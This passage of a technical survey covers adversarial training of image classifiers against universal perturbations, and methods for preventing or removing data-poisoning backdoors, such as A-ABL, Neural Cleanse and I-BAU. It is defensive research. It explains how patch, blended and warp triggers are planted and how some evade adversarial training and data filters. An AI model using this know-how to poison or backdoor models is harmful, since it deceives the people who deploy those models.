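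If the attacker can choose a perturbation for each example, the best one for a +1 example lowers x₁ by 0.5 and raises x₂ by 0.5. This changes the score by 2 × (−0.5) − 0.5 = −1.5. For a −1 example, the opposite perturbation raises the score by 1.5, so the margin falls by 1.5 in both cases.

A shared perturbation moves every score in the same direction. If the attacker adds (−0.5, +0.5) to all the examples, the margins of the +1 class fall by 1.5 and those of the −1 class rise by the same amount. Suppose the two classes are equally common and every example has a margin of 1. Perturbing each example separately reduces accuracy from 100% to 0%, but the best shared perturbation reduces it only to 50%.

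A model that resists per-input attacks therefore also resists universal attacks of the same size, but a model that resists universal attacks may still be vulnerable to per-input ones. With this linear classifier, separate perturbations can cause at most twice as many errors as the best shared one, because a shared one can cause all the errors that separate ones would cause in the more vulnerable class. In a neural network, the slopes differ from picture to picture, even within a class, so the gap can be much larger.

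### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Shafahi and colleagues trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 and attacked each with a newly computed universal perturbation. In the table, the sign update is the full-budget step described above, and Adam is an optimiser that adapts its step sizes to recent gradients.

| Training | Gradient passes per update | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under universal attack (%) |
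|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| FGSM, per input | 2 | 91.42 | 51.0 |
| Seven-step PGD, per input | 8 | 87.25 | 86.1 |
| Universal, alternating, sign update | 2 | 93.50 | 91.8 |
| Universal, alternating, Adam update | 2 | 94.28 | 91.6 |
| Universal, simultaneous | 1 | 93.5 | 86.1 |

The PGD-trained network lost only about one point of accuracy under the universal attack, as we would expect from the linear example. Universal training did better because it lost much less clean accuracy, and it also needed only a quarter of the computation. FGSM training took as much computation as alternating universal training but gave far less protection.

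Shafahi and colleagues also attacked the universally trained networks with twenty-step PGD. Accuracy fell to 17.21% for the network trained with the sign update and to 2.57% for the one trained with Adam. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network scored 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Universal training is therefore a poor choice if the attacker can compute a perturbation for each input.

On ImageNet, universal adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 10 raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image network, under a universal attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The simultaneous update was much less robust here, with 28.3% accuracy under attack and 48.4% clean accuracy. Universal training raised the accuracy under attack of a larger network, ResNet-101, from 7.23% to 74.43%.

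These accuracies could be lower under a better attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* that earlier methods produced weaker perturbations than they could have because they optimised them against one fixed set of weights. Their method varies both the model and the data during the search.

It is also hard to prove that a universally trained network resists all universal perturbations. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) measured the accuracy that a verification program could guarantee against every universal perturbation up to a fixed size. The guaranteed accuracy was only 1.51% for universal adversarial training, compared with 35.62% for their own method, CITRUS. The program could not rule out a successful attack on the remaining pictures,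 though one may not exist.

CITRUS finds an adversarial perturbation for each picture in a batch and adds it to the other pictures, since a universal perturbation has to work on more than one picture. It then calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a small range of perturbations around each added one, and trains the network to score the correct class highest throughout that range.

### One perturbation for each class

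The linear example also predicts that a universal perturbation will harm some classes more than others. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. One universal perturbation lowered the accuracy of every class except "bird". With a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy fell to about 10% or less in all ten.

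They therefore changed the training method to keep one perturbation per class. Each training picture comes with its correct label, so the program can add the matching perturbation. An attacker usually can't do this, because they don't know the class of the next picture. In the linear example, one perturbation per class is exactly as strong as one per input, since every example in a class has the same best perturbation.

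Shafahi and colleagues had not released their code, so Benz and colleagues wrote their own version of the method for comparison. With a wide network on CIFAR-10, this version reached 94.4% accuracy on clean images and 89.8% under a universal attack. Class-wise training reached 94.9% and 94.8%, so the attack had almost no effect. On CIFAR-100, class-wise training improved accuracy under attack by less, from 71.8% to 74.0%.

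### Sharing a perturbation within part of a batch

Shared adversarial training lies between the standard and universal methods. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) described it in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*. The method divides each batch into groups, called heaps, and uses PGD to find one perturbation for each heap. For example, a batch of 128 pictures makes two heaps of 64, so PGD finds two perturbations. With heaps of one picture, the method is the same as standard adversarial training.

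Let R_s be the average loss under the worst perturbations when s pictures share each one, and let d be the size of the batch. Then

$$R_{\text{per input}} = R_1 \ \ge\ R_2 \ \ge\ R_4 \ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ R_d \ \ge\ R_{\text{universal}}.$$

Merging two heaps can't raise the worst-case loss, because both must then use the same perturbation. Training with any heap size therefore also limits the universal loss, provided PGD finds perturbations close to the worst ones. Bigger heaps give a tighter limit, so the model gives up less accuracy to defend against attacks that a universal attacker could never carry out. The training also caps the loss of each picture, as Shafahi and colleagues did, so that one picture can't dominate its heap.

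Universal training changes its perturbation by only one step per batch, and Mummadi and colleagues doubted that the perturbation could keep up with the changing weights. Their method instead builds new perturbations for every batch, which makes it as slow as standard adversarial training, at 189 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10. The older approach of precomputing universal perturbations took 3,118 seconds.

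They measured robustness as the smallest budget at which they could find a universal perturbation that made the network mislabel 75% of pictures. This budget was 14.9 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 93.25% clean accuracy. Training with heaps of 64 raised it to 22.7 without reducing clean accuracy, and to 44.1 if they accepted a clean accuracy of 90%. Standard adversarial training did surprisingly well, with budgets only about 5 lower at the same clean accuracy.

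The differences were larger on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel as something such as road, pedestrian or building. The attacker tried to make the network output the labels of an unrelated street scene. With a universal perturbation, this took a budget of about 20 against the ordinary network, 62.5 after standard adversarial training and 111.7 after shared training. Standard training protected better against a separate perturbation for each image, with the attack needing a budget of 11, compared with 5.9 after shared training.

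Mummadi and colleagues base their explanation on how the perturbations looked. A perturbation made for one image can add patterns from the attacker's scene and also weaken the image's own edges. A universal perturbation can't erase edges it doesn't line up with, so it mostly adds patterns. Shared training therefore teaches the network to ignore added patterns but gives it less practice with weakened edges.

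### Democratic Training

Democratic Training hardens a trained network against universal perturbations without generating any. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) began by comparing what happens inside networks on clean and attacked pictures. They focused mainly on targeted perturbations, which make the network give pictures a label the attacker chose.

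They took the activations of all the neurons in a layer, rescaled them into positive shares p_k that add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

Entropy is high when many neurons have similar shares and low when a few dominate. With four neurons, equal shares of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Clean and attacked pictures had similar entropies in the early layers, but in the deep layers the attacked pictures had clearly lower entropies, close to that of the perturbation fed to the network on its own. Sun and colleagues concluded that a few strong features of the perturbation were outweighing those of the picture. The method's name comes from the idea that many features should contribute to the decision.

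The training uses at most 5% of the original training pictures. For each picture, the program computes how the entropy of a deep layer depends on the pixels. It moves each pixel by a quarter of the budget in the direction that lowers the entropy, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats this several times. This doesn't require knowing which label an attacker might choose. The program then updates the weights using a weighted average of the losses on the clean pictures and their low-entropy versions, both with the correct labels. Each picture gets its own perturbation, so this is not universal adversarial training in the strict sense, although it has the same purpose.

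Sun and colleagues tested the method with seven networks on five image datasets. Hardening reduced the average attack success rate from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised accuracy on attacked images from 12.6% to 69.3%. It lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 percentage points and took 19 minutes on average. The method also worked against perturbations from four other attack programs, including one that covers 2% of the image with a visible patch.

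In a comparison with Democratic Training, PGD-based adversarial training used the same small set of pictures and the same number of attack steps. Even when it used the attacker's target label, the attack success rate was 16.7% and clean accuracy fell by 10.4 points. TRADES, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked pictures, lowered the success rate to 2.2% and gave 81.6% accuracy on attacked pictures, but clean accuracy fell by 11 points. The main advantage of Democratic Training over TRADES is thus that it lowers clean accuracy only slightly.

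The 2.8% applies to perturbations that Sun and colleagues had computed for the networks before hardening. When they computed new ones for six of the hardened networks, the average success rate was 23.6%, ranging from 5.8% to 40.9%. This is a better estimate of what an attacker with access to the hardened model could achieve, though still far below the 81.3% for the same six networks before hardening.

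Untargeted perturbations, which only have to change the label, were harder to stop. They changed 90.7% of labels before hardening. After hardening, they changed 30.0%, and 55.9% on the worst network. Sun and colleagues found no clear drop in entropy for these attacks, which probably explains why training on low-entropy pictures helped less.

### Training a network to generate the perturbations

Another way to save time is to train a separate network, called a generator, that takes in a picture and outputs a perturbation. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call theirs the Universal Adversarial Augmenter. "Universal" refers to the generator, which they can reuse for training any model, while the perturbation differs from picture to picture.

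The generator is trained for ten passes through the data to raise a classifier's loss. The classifier gets new random weights at the start of each pass, and these stay fixed during the pass, so that the generator can't specialise in one model's weaknesses. The generator is then frozen and used to alter the training pictures for the final classifier. Producing a perturbation takes one forward pass through the generator and no gradients.

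On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with the generator alone had 89.37% accuracy on clean images and 25.06% under PGD attack. Most of the robustness in the main results came from combining the generator with two ordinary ways of varying training images, blanking out random rectangles and mixing several distorted copies of an image. Accuracy under PGD was 33.58% with these two methods alone and about 50% when the generator was added, and the combination had 92.29% clean accuracy. PGD training reached 68.00% under PGD but only 78.54% clean accuracy, and it took 10 hours 43 minutes, compared with 6 hours 59 minutes for training with the generator.

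These robust accuracies may be too high. The PGD-trained classifier scored 48.95% under single-step FGSM but 68.00% under ten-step PGD. PGD is normally the stronger attack, so the PGD test may have been too weak. Training with soft labels, which set the target for the correct class slightly below full confidence, also raised one ordinary classifier's accuracy under FGSM from 6.37% to 43.48% without any adversarial examples. Soft labels can make gradients less useful to an attacker without making the classifier much harder to fool. AutoAttack would be a better test because it includes an attack that needs no gradients, but Wang and colleagues did not report results for it. They also did not report results for universal perturbations, so it is unclear how well the method protects against them.

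## Does adversarial training keep a model from learning a backdoor?

An attacker may have slipped pictures with a trigger into the training set, and the defender may train adversarially from scratch without knowing which ones. The usual kind of adversarial training, with a small limit on the change to each pixel value, prevents many backdoors whose triggers are spread faintly over the whole picture. It does not prevent backdoors triggered by a small, bright patch, and it can make them work better.

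### Why it could help and why it could backfire

A common faint trigger is a second picture t blended into the original x:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, t .$$

With α = 0.1, a pixel value of 100 becomes 108 where the trigger has a value of 180. During adversarial training, an attack with a budget of 8 can change the poisoned value back to 100. It can also add similar faint patterns to clean pictures of other classes, which keep their correct labels. Training therefore does little to make the network rely on such a pattern.

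A patch is different because it stays visible in every poisoned picture despite the attack. If it turns a black pixel white, the value goes from 0 to 255, and the attack can only lower it to 247. Meanwhile, the attack spoils many of the fragile features that an ordinary network would use. In the example that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, adversarial training favoured the strong feature. A patch is also a strong feature, and in the poisoned pictures it always appears with the attacker's label.

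### Stronger backdoors in robust networks

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same kind of poisoned data. They used a clean-label attack, in which they put a sticker, the trigger, in the bottom-right corner of some pictures of the target class and kept their correct labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger on pictures of other classes and changes their labels to the target. Clean-label triggers are harder to spot but also harder for a network to learn, because the network can predict the correct label from the object itself.

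The sticker was 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet, and the poisoning rate was 5%. Adversarial training used PGD, with a budget of 0.3 on a 0–1 scale for MNIST and 8 on a 0–255 scale for the other two datasets. All results are in per cent.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
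| MNIST | adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

The attack barely worked on the ordinary ImageNet network but succeeded on about two thirds of pictures after adversarial training. Adversarial training also made much weaker attacks on CIFAR-10 more successful. With the sticker shrunk to a single pixel, the success rate was 31.1% after ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training. With the full sticker and a poisoning rate of 1%, the rates were 15.2% and 88.9%. Weng and colleagues report in their supplement that training on single-step FGSM pictures raised the success rate on ImageNet only to 18.8%.

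To find the cause, they mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the networks' predictions. The adversarially trained network relied more on features people would recognise, and they concluded that it learned the sticker as another of these features. But another of their triggers, which sets the blue values in a small region to zero, is hard for people to notice. Adversarial training still raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. The effect probably depends on the size of the change compared with the budget. Removing the blue can change a value by up to 255 steps, and the training attack can restore only 8 of them.

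The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2020, questioned whether "trade-off" was the right description and preferred the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers consistent with a class. The broader claim has persisted, however. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper on attacks and defences, summarises the experimental work as showing that models made robust to some adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors.

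Weng and colleagues also found that two filters for removing poisoned training data worked badly alongside adversarial training. Both filters remove pictures that produce unusual activity inside a network. With ordinary training and a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, 81.6% of the pictures that one filter removed were poisoned. With adversarial training and the clean-label attack, the figure was 50.1%, and the backdoor still worked 97.1% of the time after filtering. Since both the training and the attack changed, the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

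### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the type and size of the perturbations used in training. Besides perturbations that change each pixel's value by a limited amount, they tried spatial perturbations, which shift pixels slightly while changing their colours as little as possible. The training attack searches for the small distortion that raises the loss most.

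The first trigger was a 3 × 3 checkerboard, again in a clean-label attack, with 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned. When adversarial training limited the change in pixel values, the attack success rate rose with the budget and was still 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy was about 80%. The success rate dropped to nearly zero only at 16/255, where clean accuracy was about 70%. Spatial adversarial training with a small budget lowered the success rate from 100% to 3.03%, with clean accuracy of 84.21%, compared with 94.82% for ordinary training.

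Gao and colleagues suspect that spatial perturbations work because they easily distort a patch. If a distortion shifts a black-and-white checkerboard by half a pixel, each new pixel is the average of a black and a white neighbour, or about 128. Every value in the patch then changes by about 127 steps, while a budget of 8/255 allows only 8. The same shift hardly affects a large, smooth pattern.

Blended triggers gave the opposite result. When a cartoon cat was blended into 5% of the training pictures, the attack success rate was 98.47% after ordinary training and 4.56% after adversarial training with a pixel budget of only 4/255. That adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy from 94.50% to 87.17%. Adversarial training with spatial perturbations still left the success rate at about 80%. Training with either kind of perturbation stopped WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warp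 of the whole picture.

Random changes of the same kinds take much less computation, but they protected less. Random distortions that lowered clean accuracy about as much as spatial training did left the checkerboard trigger working on 44.98% of pictures, and random noise left the blended trigger working on 56.86%.

### Where the two sets of findings agree

For patches and pixel budgets up to 12/255, both groups found that adversarial training fails to prevent the backdoor and can strengthen it. The strengthening is only visible when the attack is weak after ordinary training, as in the clean-label experiments of Weng and colleagues. A dirty-label patch usually already works nearly every time, so adversarial training can't raise its success rate much.

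The results for faint triggers are consistent with this, since Weng and colleagues focused on small stickers. They did try a watermark, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial training raised its success rate from 84.2% to 90.9%. The watermark may have been more visible than the blended cat. In the journal version of their paper, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 nearly eliminated the backdoor when the cat made up at most 15% of the mixture, but only weakened it at 20%.

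The two groups do disagree about patches at a budget of 16/255, where Weng and colleagues still measured a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate may explain this, as theirs was 5% and that of Gao and colleagues was 0.5%. However, the 5% may refer to the target class alone, because a single ImageNet class contains only about 0.1% of the pictures, so a clean-label attack on one class cannot poison 5% of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, 5% of one class is 0.5% of the training set, which would make the two rates equal. The groups also used different networks and triggers, so the cause remains unclear.

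### Combining two kinds of perturbation

A defender usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial and pixel-value perturbations in a method called composite adversarial training. For each picture, the program finds a harmful spatial distortion and applies it, then finds a harmful change to the distorted picture's pixel values and applies that too. It trains the network on the result, using the label from the training set.

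Tests of composite training used seven triggers, with a pixel budget of 2/255 and a spatial budget of 0.025. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and no trigger worked more than 6% of the time. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%, and one blended trigger still worked on 22.88% of pictures. A method that repairs a finished model with a small set of clean pictures kept 88.20% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and left an average attack success rate of 7.77%. Composite training is therefore mainly attractive when no clean pictures are available.

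The 2023 version recovers a little of the accuracy by mixing random perturbations with the adversarial ones. With 90% adversarial and 10% random perturbations, clean accuracy rose by one or two points and the backdoors remained weak. When the adversarial share was 60%, most of the protection disappeared. Composite training no longer fully stopped a patch backdoor when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the training set.

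Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimises the poisoned images against an adversarially trained network. It succeeded only 2.49% of the time against adversarial training with a pixel budget of 8/255. This is weak evidence of safety, because the attack succeeded only 48.68% of the time against ordinary training, and the test did not include composite training.

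### A-ABL: filter first, then train adversarially

Composite training computes two perturbations for every picture throughout training. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, keep the usual pixel budget and remove the patches beforehand. Their method, A-ABL, uses the strength of patch triggers to find them, in three stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the whole poisoned set for 20 passes. It learns both the classes and the backdoor.
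2. Attack every training picture with a budget of 2/255, using five FGSM-like steps. Most clean pictures change their label under this attack. Pictures with a patch usually don't, because the network has learned the patch so firmly that small changes elsewhere cannot outweigh it. The program drops the pictures that keep their label, or more precisely those with a low loss after the attack, and sets the cut-off where it best separates the low losses from the high ones.
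3. Discard the network and train a new one on the remaining pictures, using PGD with a budget of 8/255.

Faint triggers pass through the filter because a small perturbation disrupts them as easily as it disrupts a clean picture. The third stage handles these triggers. The filter also drops clean pictures that resist the attack, but a network usually doesn't need them.

For example, 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures might carry a patch. With the BadNets patch, the filter kept about 41,200 pictures, about 54 of them poisoned. With a blended trigger, it kept 45,000, about 4,500 of them poisoned. The table shows what each stage contributes on CIFAR-10. The first column of numbers gives the percentage of pictures left after filtering that are poisoned, and the other columns give attack success rates in per cent.

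| Trigger | Poisoned share after filter | Filter, then ordinary training | Adversarial training only | A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.13 | 4.53 | 100.00 | 1.26 |
| Trojan patch | 0.06 | 1.56 | 100.00 | 1.44 |
| Clean-label patch | 0.00 | 0.63 | 99.97 | 0.59 |
| Stripes that vary by picture | 0.32 | 99.93 | 99.83 | 6.88 |
| Blended picture | 10.04 | 99.95 | 3.37 | 2.59 |
| Faint pattern that varies by picture | 10.49 | 100.00 | 7.57 | 4.94 |
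| Slight warp (WaNet) | 11.52 | 98.60 | 3.61 | 3.31 |

Adversarial training alone stopped the last three triggers, and the filter added little. The filter mattered for the first four, because adversarial training alone had almost no effect on them. Stopping the stripes took both stages. Only about 130 poisoned pictures got past the filter, but they were enough to plant the backdoor under ordinary training.

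Averaged over the seven triggers, A-ABL lowered the backdoor success rate from 59.19% with adversarial training alone to 3.00%. Clean accuracy fell from 83.42% to 82.90%, and robust accuracy rose from 46.65% to 47.15%. Robust accuracy was measured with ten-step PGD, so AutoAttack would probably give lower figures. Results were similar on traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, with average success rates of 1.29% and 1.83%.

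The filter adds little computing time. The first two stages take roughly 25 gradient passes over the data, while 100 rounds of training with ten-step PGD take 1,100. The main drawback is the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training always causes. For comparison, Zhao and Wressnegger ran a defence aimed only at backdoors. It kept 90.09% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the attacks' average success rate was 16.41%, and one trigger worked 69.10% of the time.

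A-ABL did worst against WaNet at a poisoning rate of 20%, where clean accuracy fell to 72.17% and the trigger worked on 14.28% of pictures. WaNet also adds two distorted pictures with correct labels for every poisoned one, so the attacker had altered 60% of the training set.

### Later tests

Adversarial training does not always protect against backdoors with faint triggers. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, a backdoor attack whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation, and reports that adversarial training made three CIFAR-10 networks more robust to PGD without lowering the backdoor's success rate.

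A semantic backdoor has no added pattern. The attacker adds natural pictures of something unrelated to the task to the training data and labels them as one of the classes. These pictures are very different from the clean ones, so training on small changes to each picture doesn't teach the network to reject them. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, use adversarial training to detect such backdoors instead of preventing them. An inspector asks a company to train a model adversarially on a known dataset, then measures how much it differs from clean models the inspector trained the same way. This method often separated clean and poisoned models completely.

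Newer filters may make adversarial training unnecessary for a defender who only wants to avoid backdoors. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) drop adversarial training from their earlier approach. Networks tend to become confident about poisoned pictures early in training, so the new method adds up the network's uncertainty about each picture over many passes and keeps only the pictures with a high total. During these passes, it also makes the network less confident about the uncertain pictures, which widens the gap between them and the poisoned ones. A new network then trains on the selected pictures in the ordinary way. The method stopped every backdoor they tried, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but it doesn't train the network against adversarial examples.

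## Can a planted backdoor be removed by finding a trigger and training against it?

Someone who downloads a finished model has its weights and perhaps a few thousand correctly labelled pictures, too few to train a good replacement. They cannot filter the training data as A-ABL does, but they can search for a trigger that works on the model, add it to the clean pictures, and retrain the model to give the correct labels anyway. On CIFAR-10, this stops a simple patch backdoor almost completely and lowers clean accuracy by one or two percentage points. It is less dependable against other triggers, partly because the search may find a different trigger from the one the attacker planted.

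### Searching for the smallest patch

Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for a small trigger that works on a given model. An early version, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), treats a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. It takes a large change to make a clean model classify pictures of every other class as, say, speed-limit signs, but in a poisoned model a change no larger than the attacker's trigger is enough.

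For each class t, the program looks for the mask m and pattern p that solve

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,t\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j} m_{ij},\qquad x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p .$$

The formula for x′ is the usual one for a patch. The loss L falls as the model becomes more confident that the stamped pictures belong to class t. The sum of the mask values penalises large patches. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean pictures.

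After one search per class, the program checks whether any patch is abnormally small. Suppose ten classes give patches of sizes 12, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median size is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 14.8. The smallest patch is 88 below the median, so its anomaly index is 88/14.8, or about 5.9. The program treats a class as a backdoor target if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

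Wang and colleagues tested this on six poisoned models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The test also flagged some classes that were not backdoor targets, including 23 of the 1,283 people in one face model. Checking that model took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per class, but stopping most of the searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

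### Retraining on stamped pictures

To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues took a sample of clean pictures, usually a tenth of the training set, and stamped the recovered patch on a fifth of them. They kept the correct labels and trained the model on the sample for one pass. On the traffic-sign model, the planted trigger's success rate fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.51% to 92.91%. Retraining on clean pictures alone left the success rate at 95.69%, so the drop came from including the patched pictures. Across the six models, the highest success rate after the repair was 6.70%.

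On traffic sign images of 32 × 32 pixels, the size test no longer flagged the target class once the planted square was larger than 14 × 14. The test also became unreliable when the attacker targeted more than eight of the 43 classes, because small patches were then no longer unusual. When nine separate patches led to the same class, one search found only one of them, but three rounds of searching and retraining reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

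Later tests disagree about which backdoors Neural Cleanse can remove. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, report that it stopped a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 but left WaNet, the slight warp, working on 99.50% of pictures. In tests by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, WaNet fell to 7.53% but a blended trigger stayed at 99.92%. In the failed cases, clean accuracy is the same before and after to two decimal places, which suggests that the size test flagged nothing and Neural Cleanse never retrained the model.

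### Where the adversarial examples of a poisoned model land

A defender can avoid the size test by using a side effect of backdoors. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. On a clean model, the wrong labels were spread almost evenly over the ten classes. A poisoned model gave more than 40% of the attacked pictures the label of the backdoor's target class. The target class dominated whichever class they had chosen as the target, and whether the trigger was a patch, a blended picture or a warp.

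The likely reason is that some neurons respond strongly to the trigger and push the model towards the target class, and an attack that follows the gradient tends to activate the same neurons. Mu and colleagues, who first reported the effect, compared the features of adversarial and triggered pictures in the last convolutional layer, near the model's output. For WaNet, the average distance between them was 48.13 when the adversarial pictures came from a clean model and 15.85 when they came from the poisoned one.

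Niu and colleagues also proved, for a linear classifier and an additive trigger, that part of the adversarial perturbation must point along the trigger. In the most favourable case, their bound guarantees that this part has about 38% of the perturbation's length, compared with about 2% for a random direction in a CIFAR-10 image. The perturbation therefore resembles the trigger much more than it would by chance, but the proof does not show that the two are nearly the same.

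A defender can therefore use ordinary adversarial search to repair a model without knowing the trigger or the target class. Mu and colleagues attacked each clean picture separately, trained the poisoned model on the attacked pictures with their correct labels, and then trained it on the clean pictures to recover accuracy. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, this reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch from 100% to 1.09%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.67% to 94.20%. WaNet's success rate fell from 99.50% to 0.46%. However, they chose the attack settings separately for each backdoor, which a defender who doesn't know the backdoor could not do.

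These results are compatible with those of Weng and colleagues, who found that adversarial training can strengthen a patch backdoor. Their training data still contained patched pictures with the attacker's label, so the model kept learning the backdoor. Here the model trains only on correct labels.

### I-BAU: unlearning a universal perturbation

A backdoor trigger usually has to work on many pictures, which makes a universal perturbation a natural thing to search for. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, start from the poisoned weights and solve

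$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C} H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner step searches for one perturbation δ that raises the average loss on the clean pictures. The outer step changes all the weights to lower that loss. This is the same problem as universal adversarial training, applied to an already trained model using little data.

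Alternating between finding a trigger and training against it worked badly. Zeng and colleagues ran this version 20 times with the older universal search of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and the backdoor's success rate fell slowly and erratically. They attribute this to the search, which adds up perturbations made for separate pictures, and these perturbations may cancel out. They add that Danskin's theorem requires the true maximum, which the search doesn't reach.

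Their method, I-BAU, corrects the gradient for an unfinished search:

$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta,\theta)+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H(\delta,\theta).$$

The left-hand term is the usual gradient, with δ held fixed. The other term is an estimate of how the best perturbation would change as the weights change, multiplied by the gradient with respect to δ that remains when the search stops.

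As a one-dimensional example, take the loss H = θδ − δ²/2 at θ = 2. The worst perturbation is δ = θ = 2, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2 and its true slope in θ is 2. If the search stops early, at δ = 1, the usual gradient is δ = 1, half the true slope. The correction multiplies the remaining slope in δ, which is θ − δ = 1, by the rate at which the best δ changes with θ, which is also 1. Adding this product to the usual gradient gives the true slope of 2. In a neural network the correction is only approximate, because the program estimates ∂δ/∂θ from second derivatives with a few rounds of an iterative solver.

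I-BAU is fast because it doesn't search for a trigger class by class. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, it took 6.82 seconds on average to reduce a CIFAR-10 backdoor's success rate to below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. On a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, the times were 7.84 and 1,865 seconds. I-BAU also doesn't depend on the backdoor targeting only a few classes. For a trigger that moved every class to the next one, Neural Cleanse left the success rate at 82.88%. I-BAU lowered it from 85.02% to 10.46%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 86.38% to 80.34%.

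### Adversarial Weight Masking: turning weights down

Updating every weight with only a few pictures can damage what the model has learned about the ordinary classes. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, therefore keep the original weights and learn a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each of them. With s for the multipliers, the problem is

$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\ \alpha\,L\big(f_{s\odot\theta}(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_1\le\tau}L\big(f_{s\odot\theta}(x+\delta),y\big)+\gamma\|s\|_1 .$$

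The inner step again searches for one perturbation for all pictures, but it limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which allows a few large changes, as in a patch. The outer step changes only the multipliers. A weight of 0.8 that helps the perturbation might get a multiplier of 0.25 and become 0.2. The α term protects clean accuracy, and the γ term lowers the multipliers of weights the model can do without.

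Weight masking and I-BAU give similar results with 5,000 clean pictures, but differ with very few. With 50 pictures and a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, masking lowered the attack's success rate from 97.90% to 11.42% and left 80.46% clean accuracy, while I-BAU left the success rate at 98.92%. With one picture per class, masking lowered the success rate to 8.98%, though clean accuracy fell from 87.83% to 76.46%. Zeng and colleagues had reported better results for I-BAU with little data, including a success rate of 4.00% with 100 pictures against a watermark trigger. Chai and Chen measured 30% to 39% for I-BAU with the same type of trigger and number of pictures, depending on the network.

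### Shared Adversarial Unlearning: comparing with the poisoned model

I-BAU and weight masking both search for a single fixed pattern, so they are poorly suited to triggers that vary between pictures. Shared Adversarial Unlearning gives each picture its own perturbation and uses the poisoned model to identify which ones matter. The defender keeps that model unchanged and repairs a copy.

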